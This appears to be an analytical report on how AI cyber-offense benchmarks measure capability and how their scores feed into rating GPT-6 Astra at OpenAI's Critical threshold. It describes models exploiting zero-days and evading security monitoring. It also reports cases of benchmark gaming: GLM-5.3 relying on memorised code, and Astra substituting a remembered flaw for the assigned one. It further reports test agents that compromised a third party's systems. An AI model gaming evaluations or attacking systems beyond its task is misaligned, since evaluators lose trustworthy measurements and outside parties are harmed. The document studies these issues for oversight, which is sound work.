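| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 18 | – | – |
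| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 10 | – | 88 |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend. Their main evidence is alias1's drop from 89% on CyberMetric to 31% on Cybench. But a difference in scores doesn't show that two tests measure different abilities. An easy arithmetic exam and a hard one produce very different averages, but they may rank the pupils identically.

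The model rankings are better evidence. Qwen3-32B scored one percentage point higher than GPT-5 on CyberMetric but solved only 10% of the Cybench tasks, against GPT-5's 28%. On SecEval, another knowledge test, alias0 beat alias1 by 78% to 72%, although alias1 solved more than twice as many Cybench tasks. But all the CyberMetric scores lie between 87% and 89%, and a test on which every model scores about the same can't track performance on other tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the general point that correlations between tests appear only when the difficulty of the items spreads out the test takers' scores.

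Among the hands-on tests, the Base and Cybench columns have a correlation of 0.76. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be almost anything from zero to nearly perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both sets of puzzles and GPT-5 leads on the ranges, but only by one range if each of the ten counts once.

The gaps in the data are a bigger problem. Only alias1 has results in all five categories, and no other model attempted the robot puzzles. The researchers gave no privacy scores to models whose providers, in their view, don't guarantee privacy under European law, so only their own two models and one commercial tool have them. Some of the attack-and-defence contests pitted whole software packages against each other, so the results mix the model's skill with the quality of its tools. The scores are also dated. *CT0* (2026)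 reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges, although with three attempts at each.

### What a statistical model does with such scores

If the table were complete and had a hundred rows, we could use factor analysis to look for the smallest number of underlying abilities that could reproduce the correlations between its columns. Factor analysis uses the reflective equation from the first section. Statisticians call λ in that equation a test's loading.

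An item response model works with individual tasks instead of whole tests. The usual version gives the chance that a model solves a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time. Because tasks and models share a scale, a researcher can compare models that attempted different tasks, which a raw percentage doesn't allow.

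Both methods can be used with one ability or several. The following example uses invented numbers for three models that take four tests in two imaginary worlds.

| World and model (invented) | Puzzles | Attack and defence | Cyber range | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, model A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 35 |
| World 1, model B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| World 1, model C | 80 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
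| World 2, model A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 35 |
| World 2, model B | 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| World 2, model C | 90 | 45 | 30 | 95 | 65 |

In World 1, a single ability explains all the scores. A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Each unit of ability adds 20 points on the puzzles and the range, and 10 points on the other two tests. Someone who had never run C on the range could predict its score of 50 exactly.

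In World 2 the averages are the same, but B beats C on the range by 50 to 30. Anyone using the average, or the puzzles alone, to decide which model is more dangerous inside a company's network would restrict the wrong one. The puzzle, contest and knowledge scores correlate perfectly with one another, but each correlates only 0.19 with the range. The usual summary statistic, the share of variance explained by the first principal component (the single weighted sum of the four tests that captures the most variation), is still 76%. One factor can therefore dominate even when the results reverse completely on the one test that bears on the decision.

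### The case for one number

The case for a single score is that general ability drives most results, so one number predicts the rest. AI testing more broadly provides a lot of evidence for this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

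Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale on the same idea. They treated each benchmark as one large item with its own difficulty and slope, and fitted one capability number per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number explained 81% of the variation on average. They also compared it with estimates from outside the data, made by the evaluation group METR, of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in these estimates on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the method, now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks.

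A stricter check is to hide a benchmark and predict it from the others. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?* for four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, using 96 model configurations. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores.

If hacking is mostly reasoning, coding and persistence applied to security, we would expect cyber tests to behave the same way. A regulator could then use a general index, or the cheapest cyber test, and lose little. The argument is good, and it explains why a new model that is much better at programming is usually better at CTFs too, but it is an extrapolation because Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no cyber tests. Ho and colleagues also say that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed otherwise for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did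 better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text.

### Item response models for security tasks

Two works from 2026 apply item response models to security tasks. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses defensive tasks. Each of eleven AI agents received 250 real open-source projects into which the researchers had inserted flaws, and had to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they were. A repair counted only if it blocked the exploit and left the software working. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, the simplest item response model, which assumes that all tasks have the same discrimination. The model placed the agents in three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on a task of median difficulty.

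The Rasch model assumes a single ability, so fitting it does not test whether there is one. Because every agent attempted every task four times, the fitted abilities also follow the ordinary success rates. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead base their case against a single score on results for ten classes of weakness, such as injection, access control and cryptography. Each of the four best agents led at least one class. The researchers recommend reporting results by class, since one score hides where an agent performs poorly.

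The recommendation is sensible, but differences in which agent leads each class are weak evidence for separate abilities here. The four best agents were within three percentage points of each other overall, and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. In a class of 25, one task is worth four points. Chance alone would produce different leaders even if performance in every class depended on a single ability and all four agents had nearly the same amount of it.

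*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the assumption. It tested nine models, each with two sets of agent software, on 353 repair tasks. It then compared a one-ability statistical model with one that also let each agent have particular strengths in certain programming languages and security categories. The two rankings of overall ability were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which supports using one number to rank agents at this kind of work. However, the comparison covered only overall ability, so it doesn't show that the particular strengths are small.

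Both benchmarks also cover only one type of work, finding and repairing flaws in source code, so they can't show whether an agent that is good at this is also good at moving through a network. OpenAI's results suggest that a model can improve at one cyber skill without clearly improving at another, since GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat its predecessor on the Cyber Range but not on CTFs.

### The shared trend

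General progress over time can make unrelated skills look like one ability, just as model size can. Suppose that a model's scores on two tests are t + u and t + v, where t is the general progress made by its release date, and u and v are skills that have nothing to do with each other or with t. If u and v vary equally, the correlation between the tests is

r = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(u))

If progress accounts for 75% of the variance in each test, the scores correlate at 0.75 across all models but not at all among models released on the same day.

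Kearns and Zhu each tried to estimate how much of the general factor is due to such a trend. Kearns adjusted for model size, and the average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The largest of three factors tracked release date fairly closely (R² of about 0.5), and adjusting for date reduced its share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that reduction is very uncertain, with an interval that includes zero. The drop was larger, at 24 percentage points, when Zhu counted each underlying model once instead of counting every setting separately.

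These results weaken the case for a single index but don't overturn it. Kearns's tests still correlated positively after he adjusted for size, and Zhu's adjustment removes genuine progress as well as any coincidence of timing. Zhu also found that several factors predicted hidden benchmarks slightly better than one average did, but only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. A single index seems to capture most of the differences between models on these benchmarks but miss a smaller part that is real.

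Whether the trend is a problem depends on the decision. A government can rely on it to judge whether next year's models will probably be better at attacking networks. But it doesn't help a company decide whether one model needs stronger safeguards than others released around the same time, because the trend is the same for all of them.

Specialised training can also make general ability a poor predictor of cyber ability. *CT0* describes a small model trained for security work that solved 21.1% of 171 Cybench subtasks. The general-purpose model it was built from, which is the same size, solved 7.6%. An estimate of the specialist's hacking skill based on its parent's general ability would have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

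Newer models are not always better on narrow subjects. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on questions from professional certification exams. On a formal standard for securing industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the usual pass mark of about 80%, and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower. The top models easily passed on ordinary office networks, so knowledge of those networks is a poor guide to knowledge of industrial ones. The questions are multiple-choice and come from exam-preparation websites, so the scores are little evidence of practical skill.

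### Too few models, and skills outside the data

Factor analysis can reject a single score when there is enough data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 134 models scored on eight benchmarks of safe behaviour. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so a combined safety score would have added together two negatively correlated measures.

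Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also show that these methods are fragile with few test takers. Studies of people often have thousands. They split their models into two halves, used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark, and remeasured those items on the second half. Without a statistical correction, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. CAIBench has at most six models on any pair of hands-on tests, and two of them come from the same company. With only three models, two factors will perfectly fit any set of scores, including those from both of the invented worlds above.

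Even with more models, a factor analysis would estimate loadings only for the tests it includes. If every software test correlated 0.95 with every other, the loading of an untested skill would still be unknown. The single score would predict that skill well if the loading were high, but the loading might be close to zero. CWE-bench leaves out 102 recognised types of hardware-design weakness because they concern circuits, not software projects, and none of CAIBench's five categories tests whether a model can deceive a person or attack a radio link.

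CAIBench's robot puzzles go beyond ordinary computer systems. alias1 solved 6 of the 27 (22%), compared with 67% of the Base puzzles. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that models have seen little robotics material in training, but the puzzles may also just be harder. With only one model tested, nobody can tell whether models that do better on other puzzles also do better at hacking robots. Zhu's method of hiding one benchmark's scores and predicting them from the rest would answer this, but someone would first have to test many more models on the robot puzzles.

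## Irregular's tests and the arithmetic of averaging

Testers who combine measurements of several cyber skills into one score must choose a formula, and that choice can decide whether a new model looks more dangerous than the last. Irregular's results from September 2026 are an example. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three sets of tests: short tasks called Atomic Challenges, complete attacks on simulated networks (CyScenarioBench), and attacks on real products (FrontierCyber).

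### Three skills and three averages

The Atomic Challenges cover three domains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines network attack simulation as tasks such as mapping a network and dealing with firewalls and file servers. Vulnerability research and exploitation includes reading code, reverse engineering and writing exploits. Evasion means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. The first three rows below show average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last three rows combine those rates with equal weights, which Irregular does not do.

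| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94 | 100 | +6 |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85 | 100 | +15 |
| Evasion | 51 | 52 | +1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 76.7 | 84.0 | +7.3 |
| Geometric mean | 74.1 | 80.4 | +6.3 |
| Minimum | 51 | 52 | +1 |

The arithmetic mean, the sum of the three scores divided by three, is compensatory because ten points gained in one domain make up for ten lost in another. A model that scored 84% in every domain would have the same arithmetic mean as Astra but be much better at evasion. The minimum is non-compensatory because only the lowest score counts. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is in between. If Astra's evasion score rose by ten points, its arithmetic mean would rise by 3.3, its geometric mean by 4.9 and its minimum by 10.

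### When an attack needs every step

If an attack requires one success in each domain, and the scores are the chances of those successes, the attack can't succeed more often than its least likely step. The lowest score is therefore an upper limit, which is 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. Sol's chance depends on how its failures overlap. If the steps are independent, it is 0.94 × 0.85 × 0.51, or 41%. If no two steps fail in the same attempt, it is 30%. Astra's chance is 52% in either case, because it never failed in the other two domains.

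Astra's advantage in such an attack is therefore between 1 and 22 percentage points. The minimum may miss most of a real improvement, while the arithmetic mean greatly overstates both models' chances of success. Multiplying the scores is better when every step is necessary and failures are roughly independent. It also shows how much a weak skill lowers the chance of success when the attacker needs it repeatedly. If the attack requires three separate acts of evasion, the chances fall to 11% for Sol and 14% for Astra.

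But attackers can often avoid their weak step. They can choose a victim with no monitoring, leave the evasion to a skilled person, or finish before anyone reacts to the alarm. The chance of success then depends only on the other two domains and rises from 80% to 100%.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a general rule for such cases. Attackers can usually carry out a threat by several routes, each requiring its own combination of skills, and a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one route. The rule therefore takes the lowest score within each route and then the highest result across the routes. From Sol to Astra, the score for the route through a monitored network rises from 51 to 52, and the score for the route through an unmonitored one rises from 85 to 100. By this rule, Astra is hardly more of a threat than Sol to a bank with a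 good security team, but it is clearly more of a threat to a small firm without one. The scores can't determine which of these victims a policy should address, and Irregular leaves that question to separate threat modelling.

### What 22 tasks can support

The Atomic suite has 22 tasks. If they were split evenly, each domain would have about seven, and each task would count for about 14 percentage points of the domain's score. A score of 52% on seven evasion tasks could have a margin of error as large as 37 points either way when used to estimate success on other evasion tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but still limited by the small number of tasks.

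Sol's own scores give a better idea of the uncertainty. In an earlier report, Irregular scored Sol at 98%, 91% and 56% in the three domains, an arithmetic mean of 81.7%. In the later report, the same model's mean is 76.7%. That five-point difference is about two-thirds of Astra's apparent gain. Against the earlier scores, Astra's gain shrinks to 2.3 points, and its evasion score is four points lower than Sol's.

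The result also changes if we count the tasks that a model solved at least once. Astra solved 20 of the 22, while Sol had solved all 22 in the earlier report. Astra succeeded in every attempt in the other two domains, so the two tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. Irregular may have changed some tasks or the test set-up between the reports, and the data are too limited to show whether models got better at evasion, worse, or neither.

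The two scores of 100% have a different problem, saturation. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the hardest Atomic tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Astra has now reached the maximum in two domains, so the tests cannot measure any later improvement there, and an average of the three scores will understate Astra's improvement.

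### Complete attacks

CyScenarioBench requires the model to combine the skills itself, so nobody has to guess a formula for combining separate skill scores. To create a scenario, Irregular's staff study a real incident and draw an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new simulated network around it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that some scenarios have monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or recorded meetings that contain a password. The scenarios stay private to prevent contamination.

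No model had solved any of these scenarios when Irregular described them in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and Sol completed 6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

None of the three averages suggested that the success rate would double. Astra's 59% is also higher than its evasion score. If every scenario required evasion as difficult as in the Atomic tasks, Astra should have succeeded at most about 52% of the time. Evasion is probably easier or avoidable in some scenarios, although with only ten scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

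Something other than evasion must have held Sol back. Irregular had found that Sol performed worse when a task required quick decisions or logical coherence over a long period. No Atomic domain tests for this, so the problem is construct underrepresentation, which no choice of formula could have fixed. A British government test produced results consistent with the scenario results. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, and Sol did so in none.

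GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the same weakness in a more extreme form. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it had strong technical skills on short tasks but completed no scenario and no FrontierCyber challenge. Irregular still judged it about as capable overall as three American models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but noted that GLM-5.2 was less reliable and had a different profile. Those three models did better on complete attacks, so the overall rating is misleading for anyone worried about autonomous intrusions.

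*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, had completed three scenarios by October 2026. The suite had 13 scenarios by then, compared with 10 in the Astra report and 11 in the earlier report on Sol, so success rates from different reports aren't directly comparable.

### Attacks on real products

In FrontierCyber, models attack current software and devices such as databases, browsers, phones and routers. Every challenge has a fixed objective, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position, including the model's access, tools and token budget. The model proves success by recovering a hidden flag. Unlike in a CTF, nobody has planted a flaw, and *FrontierCyber* says the solution is unknown when Irregular's staff design the challenge. This removes one of the main objections to CTF puzzles, which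 is that the player knows a solution exists.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra's successes included several zero-days. One was a flaw in a widely used database that let the model run its own code on the server. Another let a phone app alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Astra also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines the damage. A real attacker would need a further exploit. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

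These results are much closer to a criterion than puzzle scores are, because the flaws exist in products that people use. But the total of 86 combines two abilities. Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, which the model only has to exploit. Irregular says that these challenges and the search for unknown flaws "answer different questions".

Remembering code from training can help a model a lot on some tests of finding flaws. Pogorelec describes an Irregular test in which staff inserted flaws into open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find the changes by comparing it with the altered version. FrontierCyber's design has the advantage that this method would not reveal an unknown flaw in unaltered software.

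The disadvantage is that the scale changes over time. Vendors fix flaws, researchers publish others, and Irregular adds challenges. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the earlier report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later one. Irregular therefore accepts comparisons only between models that it tests on the same version of the suite at the same time. The Astra report says that both models were tested on the same version, but doesn't give the dates of the runs. If a law set a capability threshold at, say, 40% on FrontierCyber, the capability needed to reach it would change every few months.

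### Why Hard was easier than Medium

Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones, a gap that chance could explain. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, they and the totals are consistent with a suite of about 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges. With those numbers, the nine-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The margin would be wider if Astra used the same flaw to solve several challenges.

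The labels could also be wrong, because they are predictions. Irregular's staff don't know the solution in advance, so they estimate difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly experts have already examined the code, and the strength of its protections. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes an earlier system for rating puzzles, said that nobody can judge how hard a flaw is to find without knowing what the flaw is. A heavily examined program may contain a simple mistake that everyone has missed. Sol's success rate was about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, which is also some reason to doubt the labels.

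Third, the difficulty labels may be right for people but not for models. For example, a person might find a huge codebase daunting, while a model can read all of it. Irregular acknowledged that difficulty may differ between humans and models.

As a partial remedy, Irregular's staff review each run to see how the model solved the challenge and judge the skill that the solution actually required. But the published results are grouped by predicted difficulty, so Astra's 39% is not evidence that the model can do 39% of what a human expert would find hard.

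### From success rates to levels

Irregular's method for turning results into a capability level depends on the order of the difficulty labels. As Irregular describes it, testers calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty and plot the rates as a curve. They choose a cut-off in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below the cut-off. The method assumes that the success rate doesn't increase with difficulty.

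On FrontierCyber, a cut-off of 10% would put Sol and Astra at the same level, because both are above 10% on Hard challenges and at zero on Elite ones. The level would not show that Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. With a cut-off of 20%, Astra would still reach Hard, but Sol would not even reach Easy. With a cut-off of 35%, Astra would pass Easy, fail Medium and pass Hard, so it would have no clear level.

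The upper limit is also uncertain, because there are only seven Elite challenges. A model with a true success rate of 10% on such challenges would fail all seven almost half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra is below Elite, and a decision to relax safeguards should not depend on it.

Irregular concedes that a single level loses information, but defends using one because decision-makers often need one number. That is reasonable if the number comes with the curve. A policymaker would see from Astra's curve that the model is much better than Sol at everything below Elite, which is more useful than knowing that both are "Hard".

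### How SOLVE+ rates difficulty

Irregular rates the difficulty of its scenarios with a system called SOLVE+. The original SOLVE covered only finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* keeps these as two separate capabilities and adds four: gathering intelligence, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (deceiving people), and planning. Before testing a model, evaluators divide a scenario into steps and rate what each step demands on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. A score below 4 means a newcomer to security research could manage the step, and a score of 9 or more means it requires top expertise.

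For each step, they combine the five capabilities other than planning:

step score = ln(exp(c<sub>1</sub>) + exp(c<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(c<sub>5</sub>) − 4)

Each c is the rating for one capability, and the 4 is subtracted so that a capability rated zero adds nothing. The highest rating mostly determines the result. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2, whereas the average of the two ratings is about 2.5. Evaluators combine the step scores in the same way, then add a fifth of the planning rating once for the whole scenario.

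The formula is close to non-compensatory because an easy step can't cancel out a hard one, but the combined difficulty of many steps does raise the score. Irregular illustrates this with a ten-step simulation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range, but the whole operation scores 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher.

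The evidence for these ratings is limited. Irregular compared the original SOLVE scores of 16 puzzles with results from a 2023 competition. The scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each puzzle (on a logarithmic scale). This is good evidence that SOLVE measures how hard puzzles are for people, but it doesn't cover the four newer capabilities or show that the ratings predict difficulty for models. An early version of Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* warned that the combined score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate capability scores.

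### Leaving out malware

SOLVE+ does not rate malware development, which means writing programs that steal, spy or destroy once inside a system. Irregular reasons that malware development breaks down into ordinary software engineering, staying hidden, and finding and exploiting flaws. SOLVE+ already rates the last two, and other benchmarks test software engineering. Irregular thinks including general programming would make SOLVE+ a weaker measure of skills specific to hacking.

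This argument is sound if the construct is specialised hacking skill, but poor if the construct is what an attacker could accomplish with the model, because the attacker needs the program to work whether or not writing it counts as a cyber skill. In formative measurement, an index with a part removed is a different index.

Suppose one step of an attack requires a program that can disable unusual factory equipment, and evaluators rate the programming at 7, staying hidden at 3 and exploit development at 2. SOLVE+ does not count the programming, so the step scores 3.3, which is Easy. If programming counted as another capability in the same formula, the step would score 7.0, which is Hard. Irregular suggests using SOLVE+ scores to estimate how much a model adds to its user's abilities. If a model completed this step, evaluators using the score this way would conclude that it gives its user a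 newcomer's skill, even though it did an expert's work.

SOLVE+ also excludes physical actions, such as getting close enough to a building to tap its Wi-Fi, because AI systems can't currently perform them. Irregular accepts that these actions can be critical to an operation's success. But a person can perform them and leave the rest of the attack to the model.

Irregular recommends separate malware tests, for instance as part of safety testing before a model's release. Its published results for Astra include no malware score, so a government estimating the damage Astra could help cause would need to get evidence about malware elsewhere.

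## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Irregular's results were part of the evidence OpenAI used to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had gathered enough further evidence to conclude that the model met the threshold.

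The September conclusion needs much stronger evidence than the August one. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it said only that it "cannot rule out" that level of capability. To say that Astra has a capability, OpenAI needs results that demonstrate it.

### Two routes to Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. OpenAI justifies the threshold by warning that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

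A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, so OpenAI acted before it had settled Astra's rating. In August, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the rating along the lines of the zero-day route, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". "Well-protected" is looser than the threshold's "hardened", and the summary omits the word "critical".

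### How ExploitBench awards credit

The most striking number in OpenAI's evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collected 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript on web pages. Other browsers also use V8, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

For each flaw, the model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It then tries to get as far as it can through 16 successive steps, with V8's usual protections on.

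| Stage | Steps | What the model has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Its input makes V8 run the faulty code |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The input makes the faulty version misbehave |
| Limited control | 4 | It can read or change data inside V8's protective barrier |
| Wider control | 5 | It can read or change data outside the barrier |
| Full control | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choice |

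OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw. If the model runs its own code in any of them, it gets 100% for that flaw. Otherwise, OpenAI counts the different steps the model reached across all five attempts and divides by 16. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

By the same arithmetic as pass@12, a model with a 30% chance of running its own code in each attempt has this chance of at least one success in five:

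1 − (1 − 0.30)<sup>5</sup> = 0.83

A model that fails 70% of the time would therefore get full credit on about 83% of the flaws, plus partial credit on the rest. Lee and Brumley used the best of three attempts. They present such scores as a measure of the most a model can do and report the model's reliability separately.

Partial credit makes middling scores hard to interpret. A model that reached every step except the last on all 41 flaws would score 94% without running its own code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could come from many complete exploits or very few.

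A perfect score is more informative, because it requires at least one complete exploit for every flaw. A model with a 30% chance per attempt would almost never manage that. Even with a 41% chance, it would get a perfect score only about one time in 20. If some flaws were harder than others, it would need a higher average chance to do even that well. Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Generous scoring can't explain this result, but contamination might.

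### Contamination and the newer flaws

The 41 flaws are public, and researchers have published write-ups that may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI warned that the score may be "artificially inflated" for this reason. In one task it gave as an example, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, from 2023, then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code.

To guard against memorised exploits, Lee and Brumley's software changes the details of the test from round to round, and 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses earned no credit for them. But a model can still substitute a flaw it remembers for the one in the task. Whether that should count depends on the construct being measured. An attacker who faces out-of-date software can use any flaw that works, so the model's memory is part of its usefulness. Memory can't supply the flaw for the zero-day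 route to Critical, because nobody has published it.

OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. In each task, the model has to exploit a flaw to run its own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The notes to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attribute Sol's low score to the test's limit of 300 turns (rounds of thinking and action). With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, so Astra's lead is better described as threefold than sevenfold.

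Astra's scores of 100% and 39% are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the first score came from memory. The new test is about running code, so reaching the lower steps of the ladder presumably earns nothing. The 39.0% is also probably an average over repeated attempts, not a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8. Best-of-five scoring would raise the score to 92% if Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, but would leave it at about 39% if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others.

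The maximum is uncertain too, because OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not let a model run code. Contamination may well explain some of the drop, but the headline scores can't show how much. Comparing success rates per attempt on the old and new flaws would give much better evidence.

During the replacement test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These discoveries are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the 39% result is, because the model starts the test with a known flaw.

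### Tests on other software

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 tasks built from known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks. Each task gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model gets credit only if it develops that input into an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag.

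An AI judge also has to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw, so Astra's substitution on ExploitBench would have failed here. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it retrieved 210 flags, but only 120 of those exploits counted. Counting only exploits of the intended flaw better measures skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but counting every retrieved flag is closer to what an attacker cares about.

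Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks and Sol on 30.3%. How relevant these results are to hardened targets depends on which defences were on. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with standard defences off. When they turned the defences on and repeated the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, it solved 21. In its description of Astra's run, OpenAI doesn't say which setting it used.

In July 2026, agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a third-party AI company. This incident is a good reason to check how a model got its score. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI kept the test environment offline when testing Astra on ExploitGym.

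SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 programs, kept them private to prevent contamination, and turned them into 262 challenges. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Spence and colleagues consider it a significant problem that a user with four different answers still has to work out which is right. Test conditions also make a large difference to scores. Sol solved 31.5% of the challenges in the researchers' standard public set-up, which had a budget cap, and 55.9% in a single attempt in the results OpenAI published.

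Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's set of 22 challenges, based on the kinds of software it uses internally to run code, read files and control network traffic. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. The targets are separate components, though, and OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on them because it surrounds them with further layers of protection.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
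|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploits 41 known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| Replacement test | Exploits 20 recent flaws in V8 | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploits 869 known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Finds flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Works out how programs behave without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
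| Sandbox Bench | Exploits mostly unknown flaws in 22 components | 5% | 45% |

Astra's lead is proportionally largest on the two tests with recent or unknown flaws. We would expect this if familiarity with old flaws had raised both models' scores on the older tests. But the tests also differ in difficulty and scoring, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### The expert-led trials

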